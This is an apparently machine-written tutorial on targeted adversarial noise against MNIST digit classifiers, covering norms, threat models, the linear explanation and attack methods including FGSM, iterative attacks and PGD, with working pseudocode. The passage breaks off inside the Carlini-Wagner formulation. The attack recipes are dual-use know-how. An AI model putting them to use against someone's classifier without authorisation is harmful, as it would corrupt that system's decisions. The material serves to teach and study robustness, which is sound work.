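# Targeted adversarial noise on handwritten digits: how a small bounded change makes a classifier give a chosen wrong label

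## What does it mean to push a digit to a chosen wrong label?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong answer for it. Much of the research concerns image classifiers, programs that take a picture and return one label from a fixed list. For these, the alteration is usually a perturbation, a small amount added to or subtracted from the brightness of each pixel. Researchers often call it noise because it tends to look like noise, but the attacker computes it, and it need not be random. In a targeted attack, the attacker also chooses in advance which wrong label the classifier should return.

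Suppose a neural network trained to read digits labels a handwritten 3 correctly, and an attacker wants it to label the image 7 instead. The attacker cannot change the network's weights, the numerical parameters set by training. They can change only the image's pixels, each by at most a fixed amount, the budget ε. On a scale where 0 is blank background and 1 is full ink, a budget of 0.1 lets a blank pixel become very light grey and a pixel at 0.6 take any value between 0.5 and 0.7. The attacker can change hundreds of pixels at once, and looks for a combination of changes that makes the network label the image 7.

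### From pixels to a label

The digits come from MNIST, a dataset assembled in the early 1990s from handwriting that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had collected from Census Bureau employees and high-school students. It has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. LeCun, Cortes and Burges explain in *THE MNIST DATABASE*, the page where they distribute it, that they scaled each digit to fit a 20-by-20-pixel box, then centred it by its centre of mass in a 28-by-28 field. The original scans were pure black and white, and the scaling introduced the greys. Each pixel is a whole number from 0 (background) to 255 (ink), which researchers usually divide by 255.

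An image x is a list of 28 × 28 = 784 numbers between 0 and 1. Geometrically, it is a point in a 784-dimensional cube, and a perturbation δ is a short move from that point to a nearby one, x + δ.

The classifier is a function that turns these 784 numbers into a label in three steps. In the notation of Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, all layers but the last produce a list of scores called logits, here ten of them, z₀ to z₉, one for each digit. The last layer, the softmax, converts the logits into positive numbers that sum to 1:

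pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₀) + exp(z₁) + … + exp(z₉))

We treat pᵢ as the probability that the image shows digit i. The label C(x) is the digit with the largest probability, which is always the digit with the largest logit.

In an invented example, the image of the 3 has a logit of 9 for class 3, 5 for class 7 and 0 for each of the other eight classes. The softmax gives probabilities of about 98.1 percent for 3, 1.8 percent for 7 and 0.01 percent for each of the rest. Adding the same constant to all ten logits would leave these probabilities unchanged, so they depend only on the differences between logits. The most important difference for this attacker is the margin, the logit of the true class minus the logit of the target class, which here is 9 − 5 = 4. The classifier cannot choose 7 until the margin falls below zero.

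### Changing the image instead of the weights

Training needs a single number that expresses how badly the network does on an image with a given label. For classifiers this is usually the cross-entropy loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to that label:

L(x, y) = −log p_y

For the 3 above, the loss is about 0.02 with the label 3 and about 4.02 with the label 7. The two losses differ by exactly the margin of 4, because the softmax denominators cancel.

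During training, the images and their true labels stay fixed while the weights change. Backpropagation, an algorithm that applies the chain rule layer by layer, computes how fast the loss changes with each weight. The training program then moves the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and it repeats this many times over the whole training set.

An attacker uses the same method as training, but keeps the weights fixed and changes the image. The attacker puts the target label 7 into the loss formula in place of the true label 3, then changes the pixels to lower that loss. To find out how, backpropagation runs one stage further, down to the pixels, and produces the input gradient. This consists of 784 rates, one per pixel, each giving how fast the loss changes as that pixel gets darker. If the rate at some pixel is −2, raising that pixel by 0.01 lowers the loss by about 0.02.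 A lecture at the University of Oslo (2021) presents the simplest form of the idea, using the target's logit instead of the loss. It starts from the original image and repeatedly takes a small step along the gradient until the target class has the highest score.

The loss for a target t changes with the target's own logit at the rate p_t − 1, and with any other logit zᵢ at the rate pᵢ. In the example, these rates are −0.982 for the 7, +0.981 for the 3, and almost zero for the other eight digits. Lowering the loss for 7 therefore means raising the logit of 7 and lowering that of 3 by nearly equal amounts, so at this starting point the input gradient is about 0.98 times the gradient of the margin.

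### The problem stated exactly

Let x be an image with true label y, let the classifier label it correctly, so that C(x) = y, and let t be some other label. The attacker has to find a perturbation δ, a list of 784 numbers, such that

- no entry of δ is larger than ε in size: |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i;
- the new image stays in the valid range: 0 ≤ xᵢ + δᵢ ≤ 1 for every pixel i;
- the classifier gives the chosen label: C(x + δ) = t.

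Without the second condition, the attacker could make ink darker than black, and x + δ would no longer be an image in the same format. The third condition is a little stronger than a negative margin, because noise that raises the score for 7 above the score for 3 may raise the score for 8 even higher. The network would then be wrong, but it wouldn't give the label the attacker chose.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, instead set no budget and asked for the smallest perturbation that produces the target label while keeping every pixel between 0 and 1. If size is measured the same way in both versions of the problem, successful noise exists within a budget of ε exactly when the smallest successful perturbation is no larger than ε. Finding that smallest perturbation is hard in general, so they approximated it. Recent work often fixes the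 budget. For example, Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, search among all δ within a given size for one that minimizes the loss for the target label.

Requiring that x start out correctly classified keeps the classifier's ordinary mistakes from counting as successful attacks. If the network already classifies a particular 3 as a 7, the perturbation δ = 0 meets all three conditions. Carlini and Wagner point out that against a classifier with 80 percent accuracy, an attacker free to choose the easiest wrong label needs no change for the remaining 20 percent of images. LeCun and colleagues list MNIST test errors of 12 percent for a simple linear classifier and 0.95 percent for LeNet-5, an early convolutional network, so an "attack" that did nothing would look more than ten times as successful against the linear classifier. Jung and Szyller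 therefore compute the attack success rate only over inputs that the model classified correctly before the attack. Robust accuracy, the share of images still classified correctly under attack, is computed over the full test set, where initial mistakes count against the model, so the two figures need not add up to 100 percent.

### Four ways to measure the noise

The first condition measures δ by its largest entry, which is one of four measures used in the literature. Three of them come from the p-norm, which raises the size of each entry to the power p, adds up the results and takes the p-th root. With p = 1 this is the sum of the sizes of the changes (L1), and with p = 2 it is straight-line distance (L2). As p grows the largest entry dominates, and in the limit only that entry counts, which gives the maximum norm (L-infinity). The fourth measure, L0, is the number of pixels that change,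 regardless of how much.

The table applies all four to a perturbation that changes one pixel by +0.3 and another by −0.4, and compares it with a perturbation that changes every pixel by 0.1.

| Measure | What it records | Two pixels, +0.3 and −0.4 | All 784 pixels, 0.1 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | number of pixels changed | 2 | 784 |
| L1 | sum of the changes | 0.7 | 78.4 |
| L2 | straight-line distance | 0.5 | 2.8 |
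| Maximum norm | largest single change | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The second perturbation is much larger by the first three measures but four times smaller by the maximum norm, so a budget of ε = 0.1 would allow it but rule out the change to two pixels. The choice of norm determines what kind of noise the attacker may use. A limit on the maximum norm allows small changes to every pixel, whereas a limit on L0 allows large changes to a few. Deng, He and colleagues (2026) study the L0 case in *FocusBranch* and note that even a 28 by 28 image offers about 2.4 trillion ways to pick five pixels. Here, ε limits the maximum norm unless another norm is named. Carlini and Wagner use three of these measures but say that none perfectly captures what a person sees.

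Papers also report the size of the noise in different units. A budget of 0.1 on the scale from 0 to 1 is 25.5 grey levels on the original scale from 0 to 255. Szegedy and colleagues report the root-mean-square change per pixel, which for MNIST is 1/28 of the L2 norm of the same noise.

### What the attacker wants and knows

A targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier gives the chosen wrong label, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label. Targeted attacks lower the loss for the target, whereas untargeted attacks usually raise the loss for the true label. Every targeted success is also an untargeted one, but not the reverse, and the difference can be large because some of a digit's nine possible targets are much closer than others. Carlini and Wagner therefore report results for each attack with a random target, the easiest target and the hardest target. A verification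 program, which tries to prove that no successful noise exists, can check the targets one at a time. In *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), such a program found one MNIST image of a 6 safe from every wrong label at a perturbation size of 0.2, but at 0.3 there was a version that the network labelled 5. Any claim that a digit can be attacked at a given perturbation size should therefore specify the target or state that any wrong label counts.

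The attacker's knowledge matters as much as the goal. NIST's (2025) report on attacks against machine learning defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data. To compute noise, the attacker above all needs the weights, because the input gradient is calculated from them. A black-box attacker can only submit images and see the system's answers. If those answers include probabilities or logits, the attacker can use them to estimate the gradient by trial. The search is harder when the system returns only a label. The attacker can also train a substitute network, compute noise against it, and hope that the noise works on the real one. NIST also describes grey-box attackers, who fall between these two extremes and might know the architecture but not the weights.

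Few real attackers would have white-box access, but it is the standard assumption in the experiments on digits because a defence should hold against the best-informed opponent. Carlini and Wagner add that, in practice, attackers without this access can narrow the gap by using substitute networks. Even with white-box access, the attacker cannot change the training data, because the network is fully trained before the attack begins.

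### Where the problem comes from, and why digits remain

People were evading automatic classifiers before anyone did it to image-reading neural networks. NIST traces the subject to work on spam filters in 2004 and credits two groups with independently finding, in 2013, that gradients offer an effective way to compute the changes. One group, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, altered a correctly classified 3 from MNIST until a classifier labelled it 7. Their classifier was a linear support vector machine, a simpler model than a neural network, trained on 100 images to tell two digits apart, so any error produced the target label. They limited the total change, measured by the L1 norm, to the equivalent of turning about twenty pixels from blank to full ink. The altered image only weakly resembled a 7. The other group, Szegedy and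 colleagues, worked with neural networks, using all ten digits and photographs, and coined the term "adversarial examples".

MNIST is long out of date as a test of reading ability. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) reports a widely held view that it is too easy for current research, and *Cold Case* (Yadav and Bottou, 2019) records a decade of complaints about its overuse. For the study of adversarial noise, the easiness is partly an advantage. People recognise essentially all of the digits, so the true label is seldom in doubt, and the difficulty of the task cannot explain a network's failure on a slightly altered 3. Researchers also use MNIST because its small images require less computation. Even at this size, proving that no noise within a budget works is slow. In the MNIST experiments of *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026), with budgets from 0.15 to 0.25,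 the methods that certified any images needed on average between one and more than five hours for each. Photographs have many more pixels and finer distinctions between classes, so a result on digits does not automatically carry over to them.

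## How can small changes to many pixels add up to a different answer?

Changing one pixel by a tenth of the range from blank to full ink would rarely alter the label a network gives a digit. But a budget of 0.1 lets the attacker change all 784 pixels by that much, and the logits combine contributions from all of them. If every change pushes the margin in the same direction, the total effect can be large, and for a linear classifier it can be calculated exactly.

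### The best noise against a linear classifier

A linear classifier computes the logit of each digit k as a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant:

z_k = w_k·x + b_k

Here w_k is a list of 784 weights, one per pixel, and the dot product w_k·x multiplies each pixel by its weight and adds up the results. When the attacker adds δ to the image, the logit of the target t rises by w_t·δ and the logit of the true label y rises by w_y·δ. The margin z_y − z_t therefore falls by

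(w_t − w_y)·δ

Let v stand for the difference w_t − w_y. Its entry vᵢ is positive where ink at pixel i counts more towards the target than towards the true label, and negative where the reverse holds. The fall in the margin is then v₁δ₁ + v₂δ₂ + … + v₇₈₄δ₇₈₄. No term depends on any other pixel, so the attacker can choose each change separately. The best choice is to darken a pixel by the full ε where vᵢ is positive and to lighten it by ε where vᵢ is negative. Either way the pixel contributes ε|vᵢ|, which gives

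δᵢ = ε · sign(vᵢ)

largest fall in the margin = ε · (|v₁| + |v₂| + … + |v₇₈₄|)

The target's logit overtakes the true label's once ε exceeds the margin divided by the sum of the |vᵢ|. No noise can produce the target label if ε is below that value. The attack may still fail with a larger ε, because the target's logit must also exceed those of the other eight digits.

Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, derives this as one case of a general rule. The distance from an image to a linear boundary is the margin divided by a norm of the weight difference, and the choice of norm depends on how we measure the noise. For noise limited in the maximum norm, we divide by the L1 norm, which is the sum above. For noise limited in L2, we divide by the L2 norm, and the best noise is proportional to v, so pixels with larger weight differences change more.

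Against a linear classifier, the same noise lowers the margin of 3 over 7 by the same amount for every image of a 3, as long as no pixel leaves the valid range, because the formula for the fall does not include the image x.

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) based their explanation on how far noise can shift a weighted sum of pixels. If an image has n pixels and the weights have average magnitude m, changing each pixel by at most ε can shift the sum by up to εmn. The shift grows with the number of pixels, while the limit on each pixel's change stays at ε. They compared the effect to "accidental steganography" because a linear model responds to a faint signal that matches its weights, even when the image contains much stronger signals that do not.

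*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) gives a toy example of a classifier that relies on a faint signal spread across every pixel. Each image contains one bright line, vertical in the first class and horizontal in the second. Every pixel is also brighter by a small constant a in vertical-line images and darker by a in horizontal-line images. A linear classifier can separate the classes perfectly by adding up all the pixels, ignoring the line's direction. Shifting every pixel by slightly more than a then changes the label, although the line is as easy to see as before.

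### An example with 784 pixels

Suppose that some of the 784 weight differences are 0.02, the rest are −0.02, and the margin is 1. The classifier then assigns the true digit about 2.7 times the probability of the target. This example ignores the valid pixel range, which would remove part of the noise on a real image.

At ε = 0.1, each pixel can lower the margin by 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002, which is 1/500 of the drop the attacker needs. If all 784 pixels change in the direction that lowers the margin, it falls by 784 × 0.002 = 1.57. The margin drops from 1 to −0.57, and the target becomes about 1.8 times as probable as the true digit. A smaller ε would have been enough, since the margin reaches zero at ε = 1 / (784 × 0.02), or about 0.064, which is roughly 16 of the 255 grey levels.

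Now suppose a coin toss decides whether each pixel goes up or down by 0.1. Every pixel changes as much as before, but about half of the changes raise the margin and the rest lower it, so they mostly cancel. The average shift is zero, and the standard deviation, which measures the shift's typical size, is √784 × 0.002 = 0.056. That is 28 times smaller than the aligned shift. To close a margin of 1, the random shift would have to be almost 18 standard deviations from its average, which has a probability of less than 1 in 10⁶⁹.

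The factor of 28 is the square root of 784. Aligned contributions grow in proportion to the number of pixels, while random ones grow only in proportion to its square root. In the table, ε stays at 0.1 and the weight differences stay at 0.02 while the number of pixels changes.

| Pixels | Shift from aligned noise | Standard deviation of shift from random noise | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 1 |
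| 49 | 0.098 | 0.014 | 7 |
| 784 | 1.57 | 0.056 | 28 |
| 40,000 | 80 | 0.4 | 200 |

The attacker's advantage in this comparison is greatest when the weight differences are equal. In general, the ratio is the L1 norm of v divided by its L2 norm, and it is at most the square root of the number of pixels. If the classifier used only one pixel, the ratio would be 1, and a random change to that pixel would help the attacker half the time.

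### Fitted and random noise in experiments

Goodfellow and colleagues tested noise of this kind on MNIST at ε = 0.25, which is 64 grey levels. Their simplest model was logistic regression, a linear classifier, which they trained to tell 3s from 7s. For this model, the sign rule gives the most damaging noise the budget allows. The model's error rate rose from 1.6 percent on the original images to 99 percent on the altered ones.

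They then tested two models that classify all ten digits. A softmax classifier, which is linear up to its logits, misclassified 99.9 percent of the altered test images. A maxout network, a deep network whose units each output the largest of several weighted sums, misclassified 89.4 percent. The maxout network gave its wrong answers an average probability of 97.6 percent, compared with 79.3 percent for the softmax classifier.

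All of these attacks were untargeted. In the 3-versus-7 task, each image has just one possible wrong label, so the error rate is also the rate at which the noise produced that label. For the ten-digit models, the error rate counts any wrong label, so an attacker who wanted one particular digit could expect to succeed less often at the same budget.

Szegedy and colleagues had already compared fitted noise with random noise on MNIST, measuring both by the root-mean-square change per pixel rather than the largest change. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, yet the classifier still labelled 51 percent of them correctly. With fitted noise of about 0.06, a linear classifier and a network with two hidden layers both mislabelled every digit.

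Those two kinds of noise differ about sixteenfold in size, but the same paper compares them at equal size. Three small networks misclassified 2.0 to 2.1 percent of unaltered test images. Gaussian noise of 0.06 raised the error rate only to between 2.2 and 2.6 percent, whereas fitted noise of the same average size caused errors on every image. This result was guaranteed because the search enlarged the fitted noise for each image until the network failed, so the experiment's finding is that such small noise was enough.

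Training on random noise does little to protect a classifier against adversarial noise. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network on digits after randomly adding or subtracting 0.25 at each pixel. Adversarial noise of the same size still fooled it on 86.2 percent of test images. They explain that random noise has an expected dot product of zero with any fixed list of weights, so training rarely includes a shift like the one an attacker produces.

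For linear classifiers and noise measured in L2, Fawzi and colleagues proved that the ratio of tolerance to random noise to tolerance to fitted noise grows with the square root of the number of pixels. They defined tolerance to random noise as the greatest length at which only a small share of random directions change the label. If that share is 1 percent, their bounds for 784 pixels put this length at 9 to 19 times that of the smallest fitted noise that changes the label. The ratio is below 28, the square root of 784, because one random direction in a hundred lines up unusually well with the weights.

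They also trained a linear support vector machine to tell 4s from 5s, using 2,000 MNIST images scaled to length 1. On average, an image was 0.72 away from the nearest image of the other digit. The smallest fitted noise that changed the label was about a tenth of that, and they describe it as hardly perceptible.

### Does having more pixels make a classifier easier to fool?

Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that a linear model can have adversarial examples if its input has enough dimensions. In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) object that adding pixels increases both the shift from the noise and the weighted sum that the classifier computes from the image itself. If the new pixels and weights resemble the old ones, the ratio of the shift to the sum stays the same.

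Researchers tested whether having more pixels makes an image easier to attack. They enlarged MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200, which gave each image 51 times as many pixels, and trained a linear support vector machine at each size. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7 percent. Making them misclassify 99 percent of the test digits took adversarial noise with an L2 norm of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Dividing these norms by 28 and 200 respectively gives a root-mean-square change of about 0.16 per pixel in both cases, so the larger images were no easier to attack.

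The objection is right about the size of the noise. In the table, the aligned shift rises from 1.57 to 80 as the images grow to 40,000 pixels. If the margin also grew 51-fold, from 1 to 51, the attacker would still need an ε of about 0.064. Random noise would be less effective than before, because its standard deviation would rise only from 0.056 to 0.4. The number of pixels therefore explains why fitted noise works so much better than random noise, but how much fitted noise an attacker needs depends on the margin relative to the sum of the weight differences, not on the number of pixels alone.

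A second example from Tanay and Griffin shows that this ratio can be large even for a linear classifier with many inputs. The left half of each 100 by 100 image contains random greys, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. The trained classifier ignores the left half and gives equal weight to every pixel on the right. To reach the boundary, the attacker has to turn the whole right half mid-grey, which takes an ε of 0.5. People would also place that image halfway between the two classes, so the classifier has no adversarial examples in the usual sense, even though it is linear and has 10,000 inputs.

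Tanay and Griffin also doubt that we can learn much about deep networks from results for linear classifiers on MNIST. The noise that fools the linear models is easy to see, and in their view it roughly follows the difference between an average 3 and an average 7. Goodfellow and colleagues had looked at similar weights and found no recognisable connection with the two digits. Either way, the explanation applies to deep networks only if they respond roughly linearly to small noise.

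### Do deep networks respond linearly to small noise?

In a deep network, the effect of one pixel on the logits depends on the other pixels, so no fixed set of weight differences describes the whole network. Near a given image, however, the margin is approximately linear, with the entries of its input gradient g as weights. As before, the best noise under this approximation moves each pixel by ε against the sign of gᵢ, which lowers the margin by ε times the sum of the |gᵢ|. The approximation is accurate if the gradient changes little between x and x + δ.

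Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network is piecewise linear, meaning its input space divides into regions where each logit is exactly a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that designers favour units of this kind because nearly linear networks are easier to train, and that the same property makes the networks easy to attack. For one image of a 4, they plotted all ten logits of a maxout network while varying the noise size ε along a fixed sign pattern. The curves were visibly made of straight pieces, and wrong labels persisted over wide ranges of ε.

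Carlini and Wagner used their own attack to alter the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and of CIFAR, a set of small colour photographs. They then followed the target's logit along the straight line from each original to its altered version. The logit rose almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9 between its value and the position on the line. The softmax turns such a steady rise into an S-shaped curve for the target's probability. In the earlier example of a 3 with a margin of 4, the target's probability would still be only about 12 percent when the margin has fallen to 2.

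Indirect evidence comes from the shape of the boundary between two labels. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extended the square-root rule to nonlinear classifiers whose boundaries are nearly flat. They also considered partly random noise, where the attacker can only combine m randomly chosen patterns. If the image has d pixels and the boundary is nearly flat, this attacker should need noise about √(d/m) times as long in L2 as one with a free choice. For a LeNet network trained on MNIST, the average measured length was between 1.00 and 1.05 times the prediction, even when m was a hundredth of d, which leaves the attacker about eight random patterns and requires noise about ten times as long. Individual images varied more, but such close average agreement would be surprising if the boundaries were strongly curved.

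Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, reached the opposite conclusion about the linear explanation. They developed an algorithm that finds every point where a line crosses between linear regions of a piecewise-linear network, and applied it to the line from an image to a version with added sign noise that the network labelled differently. The line crossed many regions, whereas it would have stayed in one if the network were exactly linear over that distance. For a normally trained MNIST network, the crossings were typically 1.36 times as dense as along a random direction.

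A network can be nearly linear along a line that crosses many regions, if the gradient is similar in all of them. Sotoudeh and Thakur acknowledge that the account does not need exact linearity, so they compared the gradient at the original image with the gradient in each region along the line, giving more weight to regions that contain more of the line. The average difference was more than 250 percent. They conclude that the gradient at the image is a poor guide to the network's behaviour even a short distance away.

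These results conflict less than the conclusions drawn from them, because the two groups measured different things along different paths. Carlini and Wagner tracked the value of one logit on the way to an image found by a many-step search, while Sotoudeh and Thakur compared entire gradients on the way to an image found by a single sign step. A curve can also correlate strongly with a straight line even when its slope changes a lot. For example, y = x² between 0 and 1 has a correlation of 0.97 with a straight line, although its slope rises from 0 to 2.

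A gradient can also change a great deal without affecting the attack much. In the 784-pixel example, suppose that after the first tiny step, every weight difference of size 0.02 changes by 0.05, up or down at random. The gradient has changed by 250 percent, but the changes are unrelated to the noise, so their effects on the margin mostly cancel, as those of random noise do. At ε = 0.1, the margin would have fallen by 1.57 without these changes. They alter that fall by about 0.14, and the attack still succeeds. Sotoudeh and Thakur did not report whether the changes they found were random in this sense. Neither measurement compares the actual fall in the margin with the predicted one, ε times the sum of the |gᵢ|, which would be a more direct test.

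The networks that Sotoudeh and Thakur tested are therefore not strictly linear between an image and its altered version. All of these measurements fit the weaker claim that many small changes in a well-chosen direction add up fairly steadily. Making a network less linear would not necessarily protect it. Sotoudeh and Thakur found that the path from an image to its altered version crossed up to five times fewer linear regions in networks trained to resist adversarial noise than in ordinary ones. This is consistent with the formula for the linear case, because a network that is almost perfectly linear around an image can still be hard to attack there if its gradient is small relative to its margin.

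## How is the noise for a chosen label computed?

A deep network has no fixed weight differences that could be put into a single formula for the best noise, so the attacker has to search for it. The program computes the input gradient, moves the pixels a little, and computes the gradient again at the new image. The methods below differ in which quantity they reduce at each step and in how they keep the noise small.

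### Descending from a 3 to a 7

Biggio and colleagues used such a search to make their support vector machine label a 3 as a 7. The classifier computes one score, g(x) = w·x + b, which is positive for a 3 and negative for a 7. Each step moves the image against the gradient of that score:

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ − s · ∇g(xₖ) / ‖∇g(xₖ)‖

Here xₖ is the image after k steps, ∇g(xₖ) is the gradient of the score at that image, and s is the step size. Dividing by the gradient's length makes every step equally long. If a step takes the image too far from the original, the program moves it back to the edge of the allowed region.

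The attack could change the image by at most 5,000 grey levels in total, and each step used 10, so it could run for 500 steps. The label changed before the last step, but the attack continued because a defender can undo a narrow misclassification by shifting the classifier's threshold slightly.

A second version of the attack also pulled the image towards real 7s. It lowered

F(x) = g(x) − (λ/n) · Σ exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖₁ / h)

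where the sum runs over n known images of a 7, and h controls how quickly the pull weakens with distance. With λ = 0, the pull vanishes and only the score matters. With λ = 10, the score fell more slowly, and the final image looked like a mixture of a 3 and a 7. The linear classifier was easy to fool without this term, and an attacker who wants people to go on seeing a 3 has good reason to leave it out.

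The extra term helped in a second experiment, which disguised malicious PDF files from neural networks. The output g of those networks lies between 0 and 1, and its slope is proportional to g(1 − g), which is only about 0.001 when g is 0.999. Because the slope was so small, plain descent could not start for many files. The extra term gave it a direction by pulling towards harmless files.

### Searching for the smallest noise

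Biggio and colleagues fixed an allowance and spent it, whereas Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest successful noise, measured in L2. A program cannot descend on the label itself, which stays the same under most small changes and then jumps. They therefore used the loss for the target as a stand-in and minimized

c · ‖δ‖ + L(x + δ, t)

while keeping every pixel of x + δ between 0 and 1. The constant c acts as a price on noise. If it is too high, the search stays close to the original image and the label does not change. If it is too low, the search reaches the target but adds more noise than necessary. The attacker repeats the search with different values of c and keeps the smallest noise that works.

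Each search uses a version of L-BFGS that keeps each pixel within set limits. L-BFGS is an optimization method that estimates a function's curvature from its recent gradients. This procedure would find the exact answer if the loss were convex, or bowl-shaped, but a neural network's loss is not convex, so the result is only an approximation.

The University of Toronto's teaching notebook *Adversarial Examples* computes the noise in a few lines of code. It starts with faint random noise on an MNIST image of a 5 and takes 1,000 steps that lower the loss for the label 3, while a penalty called weight decay pulls the noise back towards zero. The penalty's strength stays fixed, so the notebook finds noise that works without searching for the smallest.

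### One step towards the target

Repeated searches are slow, and Goodfellow and colleagues wanted noise cheap enough to compute during training. They treated the loss as linear around the image, so that the sign rule for linear classifiers applies to any network. Their fast gradient sign method needs only one gradient. In its untargeted form it is

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y))

where ∇L(x, y) is the input gradient of the loss for the true label y. The version for a chosen label t appears in Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio's *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016):

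x′ = x − ε · sign(∇L(x, t))

The gradient points in the direction that increases the loss. An untargeted attack therefore adds the gradient's sign to raise the loss for the true label, while a targeted attack subtracts it to lower the loss for the target label. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, likens the untargeted step to undoing training and the targeted step to training on a false pair, the image x with the label t. Switching to a targeted attack requires changing both the label and the sign, because subtracting the gradient's sign for the true label would raise the network's confidence that the image is a 3.

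With only two labels, the two formulas give the same noise, because anything that raises the loss for one label lowers it for the other. With ten labels, the noise can differ greatly. In the earlier invented example, the image of a 3 has logits of 9 for class 3, 5 for class 7 and 0 for the rest. The loss for the true label rises at a rate of 0.018 with the logit of 7, but only 0.0001 with the logit of 8. The untargeted step therefore gives 7 about 150 times the weight of any other wrong digit. An attacker who wants an 8 has to use the loss for 8, which falls at a rate of 1.00 as the logit of 8 increases and rises at a rate of 0.98 as the logit of 3 increases.

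A single step uses the gradient at the original image to move every pixel with a nonzero gradient by the full ε. Carlini and Wagner tried the targeted version on MNIST with many values of ε for each image, but it produced a randomly chosen target label for only 42 percent of images.

### Many small steps

The obvious remedy is to take smaller steps and recompute the gradient after each one. This is the iterative method of Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*. For a target t, the rule is

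xₖ₊₁ = Clip(xₖ − α · sign(∇L(xₖ, t)))

where α is the step size and Clip returns every pixel to within ε of its original value and to the valid range. Because the gradient is new each time, a pixel can turn back when its effect on the loss changes, or end up somewhere inside its allowed interval.

They moved each pixel by one grey level per step and set the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, with ε in grey levels. For ε = 16, this gives 20 steps, four more than a pixel needs to reach the edge of its interval. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) states the general condition that, with k steps, the step size α should be at least ε/k. With a smaller α, no pixel could change by the full ε.

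Kurakin and colleagues introduced the targeted method in work on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes. An untargeted attack on ImageNet may only make a network confuse two breeds of sled dog. To get more striking errors, they targeted the class that the network considered least likely for the original image, and called this the iterative least-likely class method. They saw less need for it on MNIST, whose classes are few and distinct. The same update works for any target, so an attacker on digits can pick any of the nine wrong labels.

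Projected gradient descent (PGD) uses the same update but normally starts from a random point within the budget. Random starts let the search follow different paths, whereas a search that always starts at the original image repeats the same path and may get stuck. "Projected" refers to the return to the nearest allowed image, which for the maximum norm is clipping. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made PGD the standard attack.

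To see how much the starting point matters, they ran untargeted PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of several images. The runs ended at images that were far apart but had very similar losses, so they concluded that an attack using only gradients would be unlikely to find much better noise. Extra starts still helped on some images. Against an MNIST network they had trained to resist noise, 40 steps from one start left 93.2 percent of test images correctly classified, and 20 starts left 90.4 percent.

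### Targeted PGD on a digit

The pseudocode below uses the settings that Mądry and colleagues chose for MNIST: a budget of 0.3, a step size of 0.01 and 40 steps. Their main attack was untargeted, but this version lowers the loss for the chosen label and stops as soon as the network gives that label.

```
function targeted_pgd(network, x, t,
                      eps = 0.3, step = 0.01, steps = 40, starts = 20):

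    # x: 784 pixel values from 0 to 1, labelled correctly by the network
    # t: the wrong label that the attacker wants

    low  = max(x - eps, 0)         # lowest allowed value of each pixel
    high = min(x + eps, 1)         # highest allowed value of each pixel

    repeat starts times:
        r = 784 random numbers between -eps and eps
        x_adv = clip(x + r, low, high)

        repeat steps times:
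            z = network.logits(x_adv)
            if argmax(z) == t:
                return x_adv       # success

            loss = log(sum(exp(z))) - z[t]         # the same as -log p_t
            g = gradient of loss with respect to x_adv
            x_adv = clip(x_adv - step * sign(g), low, high)

        if argmax(network.logits(x_adv)) == t:
            return x_adv           # success on the last step

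    return "no noise found"
```

The functions max, min, clip and sign work on each pixel separately, and the network's weights never change. To make the attack untargeted, the programmer would replace z[t] with the logit of the true label, change the minus sign before the step to a plus, and count any wrong label as a success.

Suppose the target is 7 and one pixel of the original 3 has the value 0.05, a very light grey. The pixel can range from 0 to 0.35, because the lower limit of −0.25 is outside the valid range. The random start subtracts 0.04, so the pixel begins at 0.01. The gradients in the table are invented.

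| Step | Value before | Gradient of the loss for 7 | After the move | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | +0.80 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.00 | +0.30 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.00 | −0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

In the first step, more ink at this pixel would raise the loss for 7, so the program removes some. The second gradient has the same sign, but the pixel is already at 0, so clipping returns it to 0. By the third step the other 783 pixels have changed too, and more ink at this pixel would now slightly lower the loss, so the program adds 0.01. The gradient is 40 times smaller than in the first step, but the change is the same size because the program uses only the gradient's sign. If the sign stays negative, the pixel will reach its upper limit of 0.35 after 34 more steps.

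Forty steps of 0.01 can move a pixel by at most 0.4. That is enough to cross the allowed interval of a blank or fully inked pixel, which is 0.3 wide. A mid-grey pixel has an interval 0.6 wide and would need 60 steps to cross it. Forty steps is a reasonable choice because most MNIST pixels are close to blank or full ink.

### Comparing logits instead of lowering the loss

PGD finds noise within a budget but does not try to make it small. Carlini and Wagner went back to the search for the smallest noise and looked for a better stand-in for the label than the cross-entropy loss. For noise measured in L2, they minimized

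‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ)

f(x′) = max(largest logit other than z_t − z_t, −κ)

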